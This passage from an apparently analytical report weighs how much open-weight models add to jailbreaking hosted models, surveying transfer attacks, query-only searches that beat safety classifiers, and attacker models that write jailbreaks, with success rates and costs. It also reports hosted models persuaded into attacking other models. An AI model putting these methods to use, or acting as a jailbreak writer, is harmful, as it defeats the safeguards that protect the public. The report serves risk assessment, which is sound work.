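The researchers then made the task easier by choosing near-copies of the attacked model. Some had started from identical parameters and differed only in some extra training data. On these, the score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Further training weakened the attack. The model scored about 87.5% after one pass through the training data, but only about 40% with the same image after three passes, not far above the 30% it scored without an attack. Attacking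 eight near-copies together transferred strongly to a ninth, except where the ninth had learnt to connect images to language in a separate first stage.

The successful cases offer little practical help to an outsider, who has no near-copies of GPT-6 Astra to practise on. All the targets were open models, though, and the researchers stress that they do not claim transferable image jailbreaks are impossible.

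### Why one kind of picture transfers and the other mostly doesn't

Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that an image gives the search too much freedom. A short text suffix has at most about $10^{100}$ possible values, while their images had roughly $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$. With so many options, the search can always find an image that breaks the models it is run against, even eight at once, without finding a weakness that other models share.

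*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives a more precise account. In many vision-language models, an adapter converts the encoder's output into the internal representation that the language model reads. Each developer trains its own adapter, so two models can represent the same picture quite differently.

In a toy example, one network computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation of the input. A second network uses $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and $Q^{\top}w$, for some invertible matrix $Q$. The two networks give the same output for every input, so any change to the input affects both equally. But adding $\delta$ directly to the representation shifts the first output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot Q\delta$. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the best attack on the first network has, on average, about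 $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times as large an effect on the second. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to be in the wrong direction as the right one.

Gupta and colleagues argue that text is an input these models share, while an image acts more like a direct change to a model's internal representation. Their experiments mostly support this. Text suffixes transferred within the same family of models where image jailbreaks had failed, with success rates from 0% to 100% depending on the target. Attacks inserted after the adapter, directly into the language model, also transferred. However, real networks differ by more than a rotation of their representations, and the experiments left out models that process images and text together from the start.

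The account also can't cover every altered picture, because misperception attacks transfer to models that use adapters. The difference is probably in the target of the search. A misperception attack moves a picture towards the features of another real picture, such as one of sheep. Any capable vision model has learnt to turn sheep-like features into the word "sheep", however it represents them internally. A jailbreak picture is meant to put the language model into a state in which it stops refusing. Ordinary pictures don't produce that state, and nothing in training ensures that a picture would cause it in the same way in different models. Misperception alone wouldn't be enough for a jailbreak, because the harmful request is in the text, and a model that mistakes a butterfly for cats can still read it.

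### Later image jailbreaks

Several teams have since improved transfer. In *FORCE*, Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) found that jailbreak pictures depend on fine detail and on features peculiar to one model, so they changed the search to discourage both. They generated up to 100 pictures per request using one small open model. At least one picture worked for 1% to 5% of requests on Claude Sonnet 4, 1% to 3% on GPT-5 and 6% to 19% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the set of requests. Lin and colleagues report an average improvement of 70% over the standard method, but on Claude and GPT-5 the gain was at most two more requests in a hundred.

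*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to overturning the 2024 result. The researchers restricted their search to patterns that still work after being moved, turned and resized, the sort of constraint Schaeffer and colleagues had thought might be necessary. The resulting pictures contain letter-like shapes, which may be why they transfer, since most of these models can read text in pictures.

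UltraBreak, using one surrogate model and the same image for every request, got three hosted models to answer an average of 32% of requests, compared with 20% without an attack. The targets were GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all small or old. The researchers left out the most harmful requests, partly to avoid being blocked by the providers. UltraBreak also rewords the request. On open models, the rewording alone sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the success rate, so it's unclear how much of the 12-point gain on hosted models comes from the image.

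*Defense-to-Attack* (2025) reports much higher success rates on Google's Gemini, 36% to 57%, compared with 5% or less for a plain attack. This method, too, changes both the picture and the text. Its results varied little with which of three open models produced the picture, which could mean that the pictures transfer well or that the text accounts for most of the success.

An attacker can also make a jailbreak picture without gradients. FigStep, a hand-designed method, puts part of the request into the picture as ordinary lettering. In tests by Cui and colleagues on five open models other than the surrogate, the average success rate was 66.5% for FigStep and 71.1% for UltraBreak. UltraBreak's lead comes from a LLaVA model that answered 80% of the requests without any attack. Excluding that model, FigStep averages 71% and UltraBreak 67%. FigStep needs a new picture for every request, which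 takes some effort, but the surrogate's gradients seem to add little to the chance of success.

### What open encoders add

The strongest remaining evidence that gradients from open models help attackers comes from images altered to make closed models misperceive them. O-Attack misled current closed models on around four in five images, whereas text suffixes optimised on an open model for prompt injection succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the attacker instead wants help that the model is meant to refuse, the success rates of altered images on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are about as low as those of transferred text.

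Open-weight models probably help attackers a lot in making closed models misperceive images, but nobody has properly measured how much they add over other methods. Nie and colleagues compared O-Attack only with other transfer attacks, not with query-only attacks, which researchers have long used against image classifiers, or with crude edits such as pasting another object into the picture. Crude edits might work just as well against an automated shopping agent that no person is watching. Gradients from open-weight models matter more when the picture must still look normal to people, as when someone wants to get a violent image past a filter while keeping it recognisable to viewers.

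The open models that provide this uplift are also small and old by current standards. Two of O-Attack's three encoders are OpenAI's original CLIP models, and the third is a larger version from the non-profit LAION. Attackers already have copies, so withholding the next large open-weight language model would do little to stop them.

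## Experiments that use only queries to the hosted model

Attackers develop a query-only attack directly on the target model, so it doesn't have to transfer from another model. It needs no open-weight model, so its results are part of the baseline for measuring the marginal uplift from open weights.

Its drawback is that a response tells the attacker far less than a gradient does. How much less depends on what the service returns.

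### What one query reveals

Probabilities are the most useful thing a service can return to an attacker. A language model writes one word fragment, or token, at a time, after calculating a probability for every possible next token. Some services return these probabilities for the few most likely tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that they carry much more information than the text alone. An attacker can use them to see how close the model came to agreeing, even when it refused.

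Suppose a small change to the input raises the chance that the model complies from 1% to 2%. An attacker who can only count answers and refusals needs about 2,300 tries of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the service reports the probability, a few queries are enough, though one may not be, because the reported values vary slightly between identical requests.

The text of a refusal is less precise, but it may show what triggered the refusal or how the model interpreted the request. A person or an attack-writing model can use that to revise the prompt.

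A safeguard classifier reveals least, because the attacker learns only whether it blocked the input. That is at most one bit of information, as much as a coin toss gives, and usually far less. If a share $q$ of attempts gets through, each response carries on average

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits. When one attempt in 1,000 gets through, that comes to about 0.011 bits, so the attacker needs nearly 90 responses to collect a single bit. If the classifier blocks everything, the attacker learns nothing, not even which failed attempt came closest.

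### Searches guided by token probabilities

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, combined a hand-written prompt template with an automated search for a suffix. Like the 2023 transfer attack, the search aimed to make the model begin its reply by agreeing to the request, but it used the hosted model's token probabilities instead of a surrogate's gradients. The team tried 50 harmful requests and counted a success only when GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the reply the top score.

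| Target | Template alone | Template and search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-4o, with a template written for it | 72% | 100% |

The 2023 suffixes had made an earlier GPT-4 comply with fewer than half of requests. The request sets and judges differ, but an attacker in 2024 probably did better by searching directly on the hosted model than by transferring suffixes from a surrogate.

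The hand-written template mattered a great deal. The team's general template had no success on GPT-4o, and adding the search hardly helped. The search had a workable starting point only after a person rewrote the template for that model.

Claude has never returned token probabilities, so the team could not run the search on it. Instead, they combined the template with suffixes found on GPT-4, which made these transfer attacks from another company's hosted model rather than an open-weight one. They succeeded on 100% of requests to Claude 3 Sonnet, 98% to Claude 3 Haiku and 96% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but on none to Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus. A separate method used a feature of Anthropic's interface that let users write the beginning of Claude's reply. Without any search, it succeeded on 100% of requests to every Claude model tested, although the judge made several mistakes on Claude 2.1.

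Providers have since closed most of this channel. OpenAI had already changed one interface setting by the time Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote, which disabled two earlier attacks that depended on it. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, a paper on using language models as graders, lists which closed models return token probabilities, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, covers the newer ones:

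| Model | Release | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 2024–2025 | 20 likeliest tokens |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | none |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | December 2025, March 2026 | 5 likeliest tokens, in some configurations |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 2026 | none |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 2026 | only with reasoning switched off |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 20 likeliest tokens |
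| Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro | November 2025, February 2026 | none |
| All Claude models | – | none |

*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced logprobs support on Google's cloud platform in July 2025, but four months later Google released Gemini 3.0 Pro without it. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether the missing support was a fault (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*) and was told that the service was working as intended.

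Jailbreaks may not be the main reason for these changes. Researchers have also used token probabilities to recover hidden prompts and details of a closed model's internal structure, which companies want to keep secret. The attack as published no longer runs on the strongest models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, but it could still run on some of OpenAI's smaller models.

In late 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned token probabilities. These included the services for every xAI model then available, but many of the others ran open-weight models such as Llama and DeepSeek. An attacker gains little from an open-weight model's token probabilities, because anyone can download the model and compute its gradients.

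### Many tries with no guidance

An attacker who gets only text back can still try random variations of a request until one works. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent each of 159 harmful requests up to 10,000 times, randomly changing its spelling and appearance but keeping it readable. The attack did not use earlier replies to choose later variations, and it stopped when it got a harmful reply. The researchers read every reply that their automated judge flagged, and counted partial answers as successes.

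At least one altered version worked for 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% to Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single unaltered request worked 0.6% of the time on Claude and never on Gemini. With 500 tries, altering the text got between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests answered as sending the original repeatedly.

Hughes and colleagues fitted a formula to the results. If $S(N)$ is the share of requests answered within $N$ tries, then approximately

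$$-\ln S(N) = a N^{-b},$$

where $a$ reflects how hard the model is to break at the start and $b$ how quickly more tries help. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 tries got 41% of requests answered and 10,000 got 78%. Those two results give $a \approx 3.2$ and $b \approx 0.28$, so every tenfold increase in tries divides $-\ln S$ by about 1.9:

| Tries per request | Share answered | Gain from ten times more tries |
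|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41% (measured) | – |
| 1,000 | 62% (formula) | 21 points |
| 10,000 | 78% (measured) | 16 points |
| 100,000 | 88% (formula) | 10 points |

The success rate rises much more slowly with repeated tries than it would if every request had the same chance of success on each try. In that case, a rate of 41% after 100 tries would become more than 99% after 1,000. Because requests differ in difficulty, the easy ones succeed early and the hard ones remain. Requests that were hard on one model also tended to be hard on the others.

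The last row of the table is only a rough guide. When Hughes and colleagues used their first 1,000 tries to predict the final success rates, their predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average and usually underestimated success on the easier models. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that success does not follow this kind of formula cleanly. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) adds that the number of tries is meaningful only if the tries differ, and recommends reporting how many distinct replies an attack produced.

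Running Best-of-N with 100 tries on GPT-4o cost only $9 and got half the requests answered. But when the team resent text prompts that had worked, they got a harmful answer only about 30% of the time, and every new request needed its own search.

Best-of-N needed fewer tries when the researchers combined it with another attack. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the standard version took about 6,000 tries to reach a 74% success rate. With a fixed preamble in front of each request, it took 274, even though the preamble alone had worked on only 6.3% of requests. The researchers had built the preamble from the replies of hosted models. So attackers can combine two methods, as in the earlier example of hand-written prompts and transferred suffixes, without using an open-weight model for either.

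These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models date from 2024, and the researchers switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, as they expected an attacker would. An attacker today would also have to get past stronger classifiers.

### An attack that learned one bit per query

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, showed in February 2026 that an automated search can get past a classifier that reveals almost nothing to the attacker. This lack of feedback was supposed to stop such searches. The attack, described in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, repeatedly queried the service to find text that would get harmful questions past the classifier. It used no surrogate, gradients or token probabilities, and relied only on whether the service blocked each input.

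*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) reports tests in November 2025 on two deployed systems, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-5's input classifier. Both tests concerned biological misuse, and the researchers scored replies to questions they had not used when searching for the jailbreak.

| | Anthropic's classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
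|---|---|---|
| Cost of the search | about $330 | about $210 |
| Queries | about 660,000 | about 800,000 |
| Average score before the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Average score with further prompting | 68% | not reported |
| Best reply in 50, with the attack alone | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Best reply in 50, with further prompting | 80.4% | not reported |

The percentages measure how many of the technical details on a checklist appeared in a reply. They are not attack success rates, so a score of 68% does not mean that the model answered 68% of the questions. Scoring replies this way is a stricter test than checking whether the model refused.

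The average scores also cover only attempts in which the system returned some text, a detail that Davies and colleagues explain but UK AISI's public summary omits. Counting the attempts that a classifier blocked or the model refused would lower the average. For example, if a third of attempts had returned nothing, 75.6% would fall to about 50%. But an attacker can usually try again, so the best reply in 50 is a better guide to what a persistent attacker could get.

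Unlike Best-of-N, the search produced universal jailbreaks, which worked on a range of new questions, so an attacker would need to run the search only once. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty programme. Human attackers in that programme had found only one such jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, working against an earlier version of the classifiers. Random variation in the style of Best-of-N made no progress even against a simple classifier that the researchers had made from GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model.

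The attack was harder than its low dollar cost suggests. The institute spent months developing it and left parts of the method out of the published version. Even with the institute's help, a researcher at a leading AI company took several weeks to reproduce the attack. Few criminals have that kind of expertise, and Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled attackers with smaller query budgets.

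The attack was also not fully automatic. It targeted only the classifiers, and the researchers used a simple hand-written jailbreak to stop the main model from refusing. The experiment therefore measured a query-only search combined with a hand-written prompt. The researchers say that such jailbreaks are much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers, which fits the weak results for refusal training on its own.

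The most important caveat is that the researchers ran the attack from accounts that were exempt from bans, while an ordinary user would have triggered many flags. If a provider closed each account after 100 blocked requests, and the classifier blocked half of the 660,000 queries, the attacker would go through 3,300 accounts, and the $330 does not include their cost.

Both companies have since added measures against this attack, so the published scores apply to the safeguards of November 2025 and probably overstate how well it would work now. Anthropic's early tests suggest that classifiers which read a model's internal activity may resist the attack better than those which read only text. Switching at random between two similar classifiers may also help, even if the attack can beat each one alone.

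### Whether attackers need a surrogate

Attackers do not need a surrogate to break strong classifiers. The attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems used none, and the human-written jailbreak that accompanied it didn't need one. Davies and colleagues say they knew of no earlier transfer attack or other automated method that had produced a universal jailbreak for biological misuse against these two systems.

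They argue more generally that attacks which use the target's decisions tend to beat attacks that rely only on transfer. Part of their evidence is a 2017 study in which transfer attacks often failed to make image classifiers give a chosen wrong answer. O-Attack has since made that evidence out of date for images, but the low transfer rates on recent hosted models still support the argument for text.

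A surrogate's gradients therefore seem to add little to the chance of breaking a text safeguard when the attacker has unlimited queries and accounts. A surrogate's benefit is less clear for an attacker limited to a few hundred blocked requests. A query-only search would stop long before it succeeded, so the surrogate would have to be compared with hand-written prompts instead. It could help if the attacker used it to do part of the search offline, because even a rough starting point might save thousands of queries to the live service.

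The two attacks that OpenAI's interface change disabled sometimes used an open-weight model to find promising changes, then tested them on the hosted model. But these attacks relied on token probabilities, and nobody has shown that the same approach works when the only feedback is whether a private classifier blocked the input. That would require an open-weight classifier that makes roughly the same mistakes as the private one.

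Open-weight models might also help an attacker write the search program. Much of the effort behind Boundary Point Jailbreaking went into months of development. The agents in *Claudini*, including the open-weight Kimi K2.6, could already improve published attack algorithms, but they had gradients and a library of known methods. Inventing a search that learns from single bits of feedback may be considerably harder. If an open-weight model could do it, though, less skilled people could use a query-only attack without needing the model as a surrogate.

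## Experiments with open models as practice targets and attack writers

Attackers can also use open-weight models without computing gradients, as private practice targets or as attack writers. Both uses produce ordinary readable text.

### Practising on an open model

Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, tested how well attacks developed on an open model work on hosted ones. Their search produces a simulated conversation that ends in a harmful request. A small open model writes each candidate conversation, an open practice target receives it as a single query and replies, and an open judge model scores the reply for harm from 0 to 5. The writing model then receives high-scoring conversations as examples for its next attempt.

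The team used 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and allowed 100 attempts at each. A score of 4 means nearly complete instructions that a competent person could finish with a little research. On gpt-oss-120b, the hardest of four practice targets, 40% of requests reached that score within ten attempts and 90% within 100. The researchers then took 40 conversations that had scored 5 on gpt-oss-120b and sent them unchanged to five hosted models:

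| Hosted model | Scored 4 or 5 | Scored 5 | Scored 0 (full refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 40 (90%) | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 28 of 40 (70%) | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 of 40 (70%) | 9 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 3 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 40 (15%) | 2 | 25 |

The 70% success rate on GPT-5 is far higher than the rate of less than 2% for gibberish suffixes, although those suffixes were made for a different task, prompt injection.

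The 70% figure overstates the success rate because it leaves out the requests on which practice had failed. The 28 successes are at most 56% of the original 50 requests. The judge was gpt-oss-120b itself, and the researchers did not check its scores against human ratings.

The experiment also doesn't measure marginal uplift on the hosted models, because the team didn't send them the plain requests or any hand-written jailbreaks. The team did make that comparison on gpt-oss-120b, the practice target. A collection of human-written jailbreaks scored at least 4 on 8% of requests, and Crescendo, a hand-designed method that escalates over several turns, did so on 56%. The automated search beat Crescendo by 34 percentage points. It succeeded partly by rewording the requests, since the last message of each evolved conversation, sent alone, still scored at least 4 on 48% of requests, while the original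 HarmBench wording never did.

The clearer advantage of practicing on open models is that the attack is harder to detect. It made up to 100 practice attempts per request on machines that no provider monitors, then sent the hosted service one query per conversation. Boundary Point Jailbreaking needed hundreds of thousands of live queries, but it also beat dedicated classifiers, whereas the replayed conversations mostly had to overcome only ordinary refusals.

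### Which open model to practise on

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues recommend practising on larger open models, because attacks developed on them seem to transfer more widely. They base this on replaying conversations among their four open targets. Each cell shows the share that scored at least 4:

| Practised on | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 70B | gpt-oss-120b | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
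| Qwen3-8B | – | 16% | 64% | 2% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82% | – | 70% | 24% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 8% | – | 6% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 70% | 72% | 46% | – | 63% |

Model size doesn't explain these results well. Practice on the 20-billion-parameter model transferred much better on average than practice on the 70-billion-parameter one. The average for gpt-oss-120b is also inflated because it excludes the hardest target, which is gpt-oss-120b itself. On Qwen and Llama, the two targets shared by both gpt-oss versions, practice on the smaller version transferred better, by 82% to 70% on Qwen and 70% to 46% on Llama.

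Shared origin seems to matter more. Conversations developed on one gpt-oss model worked on the other 72% or 24% of the time, depending on the direction. Those developed on Qwen and Llama worked 8% to 16% of the time on the smaller gpt-oss model and 2% to 6% on the larger. This gives some support to the earlier guess about using a surrogate from the target's own developer. But the results on hosted models don't support it, because attacks practised on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b worked exactly as well on Google's Gemini 3 Flash as on OpenAI's GPT-5.

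### One model attacks another

Attack-writing models usually work in a loop with a judge that scores each of the target's replies. The attack-writing model then uses the reply and the score to revise its prompt. Chao, Robey and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. A later version, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), develops several prompts at once and drops the weak ones.

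The loop needs no gradients or token probabilities, but it needs a model that will write jailbreaks. Early experiments used open models with little safety training, such as Vicuna. In later ones, researchers often retrain a more capable open model until it stops refusing.

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) used a simpler set-up in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*. They gave four reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, a written instruction to jailbreak another model and no further guidance. Each attacker held ten-turn conversations with nine target models about 70 harmful requests. Three language models scored the targets' replies, giving the top score only to a detailed guide that a layperson could follow.

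The study's headline success rate is 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. But a request counts if any of the four attackers got a top-scoring reply from any of the nine targets, which gives each request 36 chances. The rates for individual attackers and targets also correspond to whole numbers of requests out of 70, so they appear to pool results in the same way:

| Attacker | Weights | Requests with a top-scoring reply from some target |
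|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | open | 63 of 70 (90%) |
| Grok 3 Mini | closed | 61 of 70 (87%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | closed | 50 of 70 (71%) |
| Qwen3 235B | open | 9 of 70 (13%) |

The best open attacker, DeepSeek-R1, and the best closed one, Grok 3 Mini, were only two requests apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The preprint (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) gives 95% confidence intervals of about 81–95% for DeepSeek-R1 and 77–93% for Grok 3 Mini. Qwen3 failed mainly because it kept revealing its tactics to the target or lost track of its role as attacker. Both closed models carried out the attacks without being jailbroken first, so in 2025 an attacker did not need open weights to get a model that would write attacks.

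The choice of target mattered more. All four attackers together got a top-scoring reply from Claude Sonnet 4 on 2 of the 70 requests, compared with 43 for GPT-4o and 63 for the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.

Two control experiments show that much of the attacks' success came from the conversations themselves. When the researchers sent the requests directly, no target gave a top-scoring reply to more than about 4% of them. When DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, played the attacker on ten of the requests, only 4 of the targets' 900 replies got the top score. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning is essential to this kind of attack. One substitute model may be too little evidence for that, but reasoning plausibly helps an attacker read a refusal and plan a way round it.

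The researchers also tried a simple defence, adding a fixed safety instruction to every message the target received. It told the target to refuse if the conversation had been escalating towards harm. Only 5 of 900 prompts from DeepSeek-R1 then drew a top-scoring reply. The researchers did not measure how many harmless requests the instruction would block.

### How the gap in ability affects success

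If better models make better attackers, each stronger open release could weaken the safeguards of hosted models already in use. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested this premise on more than 600 attacker–target pairs. The attackers were 22 open models that the researchers had retrained to stop refusing. The 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For each pair, the researchers ran up to four attack methods, including PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts per request, and recorded the success rate of the best method.

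They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, as the measure of ability. If $a$ is the attacker's share of correct answers and $t$ the target's, the capability gap is

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is zero for equally able models and negative when the target is stronger. The share of requests answered then follows an S-shaped curve,

$$\text{success} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(k\delta + b)}}.$$

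Panfilov and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each target. The median curve has $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$, excluding a few early Llama models that it fitted badly.

Take an attacker that answers 62% of the exam correctly, about the level of the strongest one in the study, and a target that answers 85%. The gap is $0.49 - 1.73 = -1.24$, and the curve predicts that the target will answer about 5% of the harmful requests. Other combinations give:

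| Attacker's exam score | Target scores 85% | Target scores 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 5% | 2% |
| 80% | 20% | 10% |
| 85% | 31% | 17% |
| 90% | 50% | 31% |

Each column shows an existing hosted model becoming easier to break as stronger attackers appear. But on the diagonal, where the best attacker and the best target improve together from 85% to 90%, predicted success stays at 31%. So the danger depends less on how good open models are than on the capability lag, meaning how far they trail the hosted ones.

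The curve describes a typical target, and safety training can move a model well away from it. The early Llama models were much harder to break than expected from their exam scores, although later Llama models returned to the trend. Exam scores are also less useful near the top of the scale, where a few more correct answers greatly change the calculated gap. Attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores in social-science subjects than with their scores in science and engineering, perhaps because the attacks rely on persuasion. The closed models served only as targets, so the study can't show whether an open attacker does better than a closed one of equal ability.

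### Results on models released in 2026

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, provides the largest test on recent hosted models. Franco used open Qwen models with their refusals removed to attack three of Anthropic's models, with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A reply counted only if at least four of five judge models from different companies rated it harmful:

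| Method | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated revision (PAIR) | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| One persuasive rewording, no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises such as ciphers | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The first three rows give the share of requests answered, and the last gives the share of attempts. Franco ran PAIR on only some of the requests.

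These rates are much lower than those from 2025, partly because the judging was strict. During the PAIR attack on Opus 4.8, the judge inside the loop flagged many successes, but the panel confirmed only 15.5% of them. The attackers were also mid-sized models, and the curve predicts low success when targets are much more capable than attackers, as they were here.

However, ability doesn't explain the differences between the three targets. Fable 5.1, the newest, was the easiest to break, though this might be partly because it faced a newer Qwen attacker than the other two. Much of Fable 5's advantage under tree search seems to come from how often it returned no answer. Among prompts that did get an answer, tree search succeeded about equally often on Fable 5 (9.7%) and Opus 4.8 (10.1%).

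Franco concludes that even the best models remain "reliably breakable" under sustained automated pressure. That is fair if it means that an attacker with thousands of different requests will get some answered, but it is weaker evidence about an attacker who needs one particular answer. The requests range from cyberattacks to copyright infringement and misinformation, and both Fable models gave almost nothing on exploit development and ransomware. Successful attacks usually needed only one or two revisions, so an attacker who is still failing after that may gain little from continuing.

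*ADVERSA* (2026) reports higher rates from a far smaller test, in which an attack-writing model held five conversations with each target. It jailbroke Claude Opus 4.6 in two of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in one each. These are too few conversations to rank the models reliably. The attacking model also refused to write three of the ten possible attack turns against Gemini, so some of Gemini's apparent resistance came from those refusals.

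### Hosted models as attack writers

Neither of these tests shows that the attacker needed an open model. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) examined the alternative of persuading a hosted model to carry out the attack. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, held a long conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet until it agreed to help with jailbreaking. The researchers then reused the conversation, unedited, on other models, and it worked on nearly every hosted model they tried, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

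The persuaded models repeatedly planned an attack, talked to the target and reviewed what had gone wrong. They first chose their own strategies, and if those failed they tried eight that human experts had supplied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got GPT-4o to answer 97.5% of 200 HarmBench requests, about as many as expert human attackers managed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a tougher target. o3 did best against it, at 60.5%, but the best other attack in the comparison scored higher. o3's figure may also be inflated, because o3 was the final judge of its own successes.

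No attacking model found a useful jailbreak in its first cycle, before it had seen how the target responded. Reasoning models improved fastest after that. An attacker therefore benefits from using a capable model that can learn from failures, and in early 2025 the most capable models were hosted. Kritz and colleagues chose hosted models partly for that reason, and partly because someone with an open model can retrain it instead of persuading it to help with attacks.

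The conversation failed with two models. An earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept reverting to refusals. The open-weight DeepSeek-R1 mistakenly treated the harmful request as one it should carry out itself. But DeepSeek-R1 was the most successful attacker in Hagendorff and colleagues' experiment, so the wording of the instructions, rather than a lack of ability, probably caused its failure here.

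On this evidence, using open models to write attacks added little to the chance of success in 2025, because hosted models that complied, either readily or after persuasion, were about as good. Open models were more convenient because they don't start refusing partway through. They also offered privacy, whereas an attacker who uses one company's hosted model to attack another's leaves records with both companies, and the first company's records contain the whole plan.

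The same may not hold for the models of late 2026. Providers have had well over a year to train their models against this kind of persuasion, and the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted it, which shows that a hosted model can be trained to refuse such work. Professional red-teamers now use jailbroken open models for some of their preparation because hosted ones refuse.

The median curve gives a rough estimate of how much an open model adds. Suppose the target scores 90% on the exam, the best open model scores 85%, and the best hosted model that will still write attacks scores 80%. Predicted success is 17% with the open attacker and 10% with the hosted one, so the marginal uplift is 7 percentage points, provided no other route does better. If the attacker can instead persuade a hosted model that scores 90% to write attacks, predicted success is 31% and the open model adds nothing. The uplift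 therefore depends on whether attackers can still persuade the most capable hosted models to help, which the published experiments tested only on models from 2025 and earlier.

### Retraining the attacker

Open weights also let the attacker change the attack-writing model. In September 2025 Transluce, a research lab, reported using reinforcement learning to train small open models to write jailbreaks for 48 high-risk tasks. Their success rates were 78% on GPT-5-main, the version of GPT-5 that answers without extended reasoning, 92% on Claude Sonnet 4 and 90% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hagendorff and colleagues' four attackers together got a top-scoring reply from Claude Sonnet 4 on 2 of 70 requests. The tasks and judges differ, so the whole difference can't be attributed to training, but the small models beat much more capable ones more often than expected from the capability curve. Panfilov and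 colleagues had already noted that an exam score may not reflect the skill of a model trained specially to attack.

*Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what retraining adds in a more controlled way. The attacker, an open Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, writes a batch of prompts for one harmful request and sends them to the target. The method then adjusts a small set of added parameters to make the highest-scoring prompts more likely, and the model writes the next batch. The method erases these adjustments before the next request. The comparison attacker is the same model without any retraining, and both attackers get 120 attempts per request.

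| Target | Unchanged attacker | Retrained during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63.5% | 76.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.2% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.2% | 63.7% |

These figures are the percentages of HarmBench requests answered, averaged over three ways of writing the prompts. Retraining raised the percentage in every combination, by 16.5 percentage points on average. Some of this gain may not be real, because the final judge included a classifier that had rewarded the attacker during training. Training against a judge can teach an attacker to elicit replies that the judge rates as more harmful than they are, as well as replies that are harmful.

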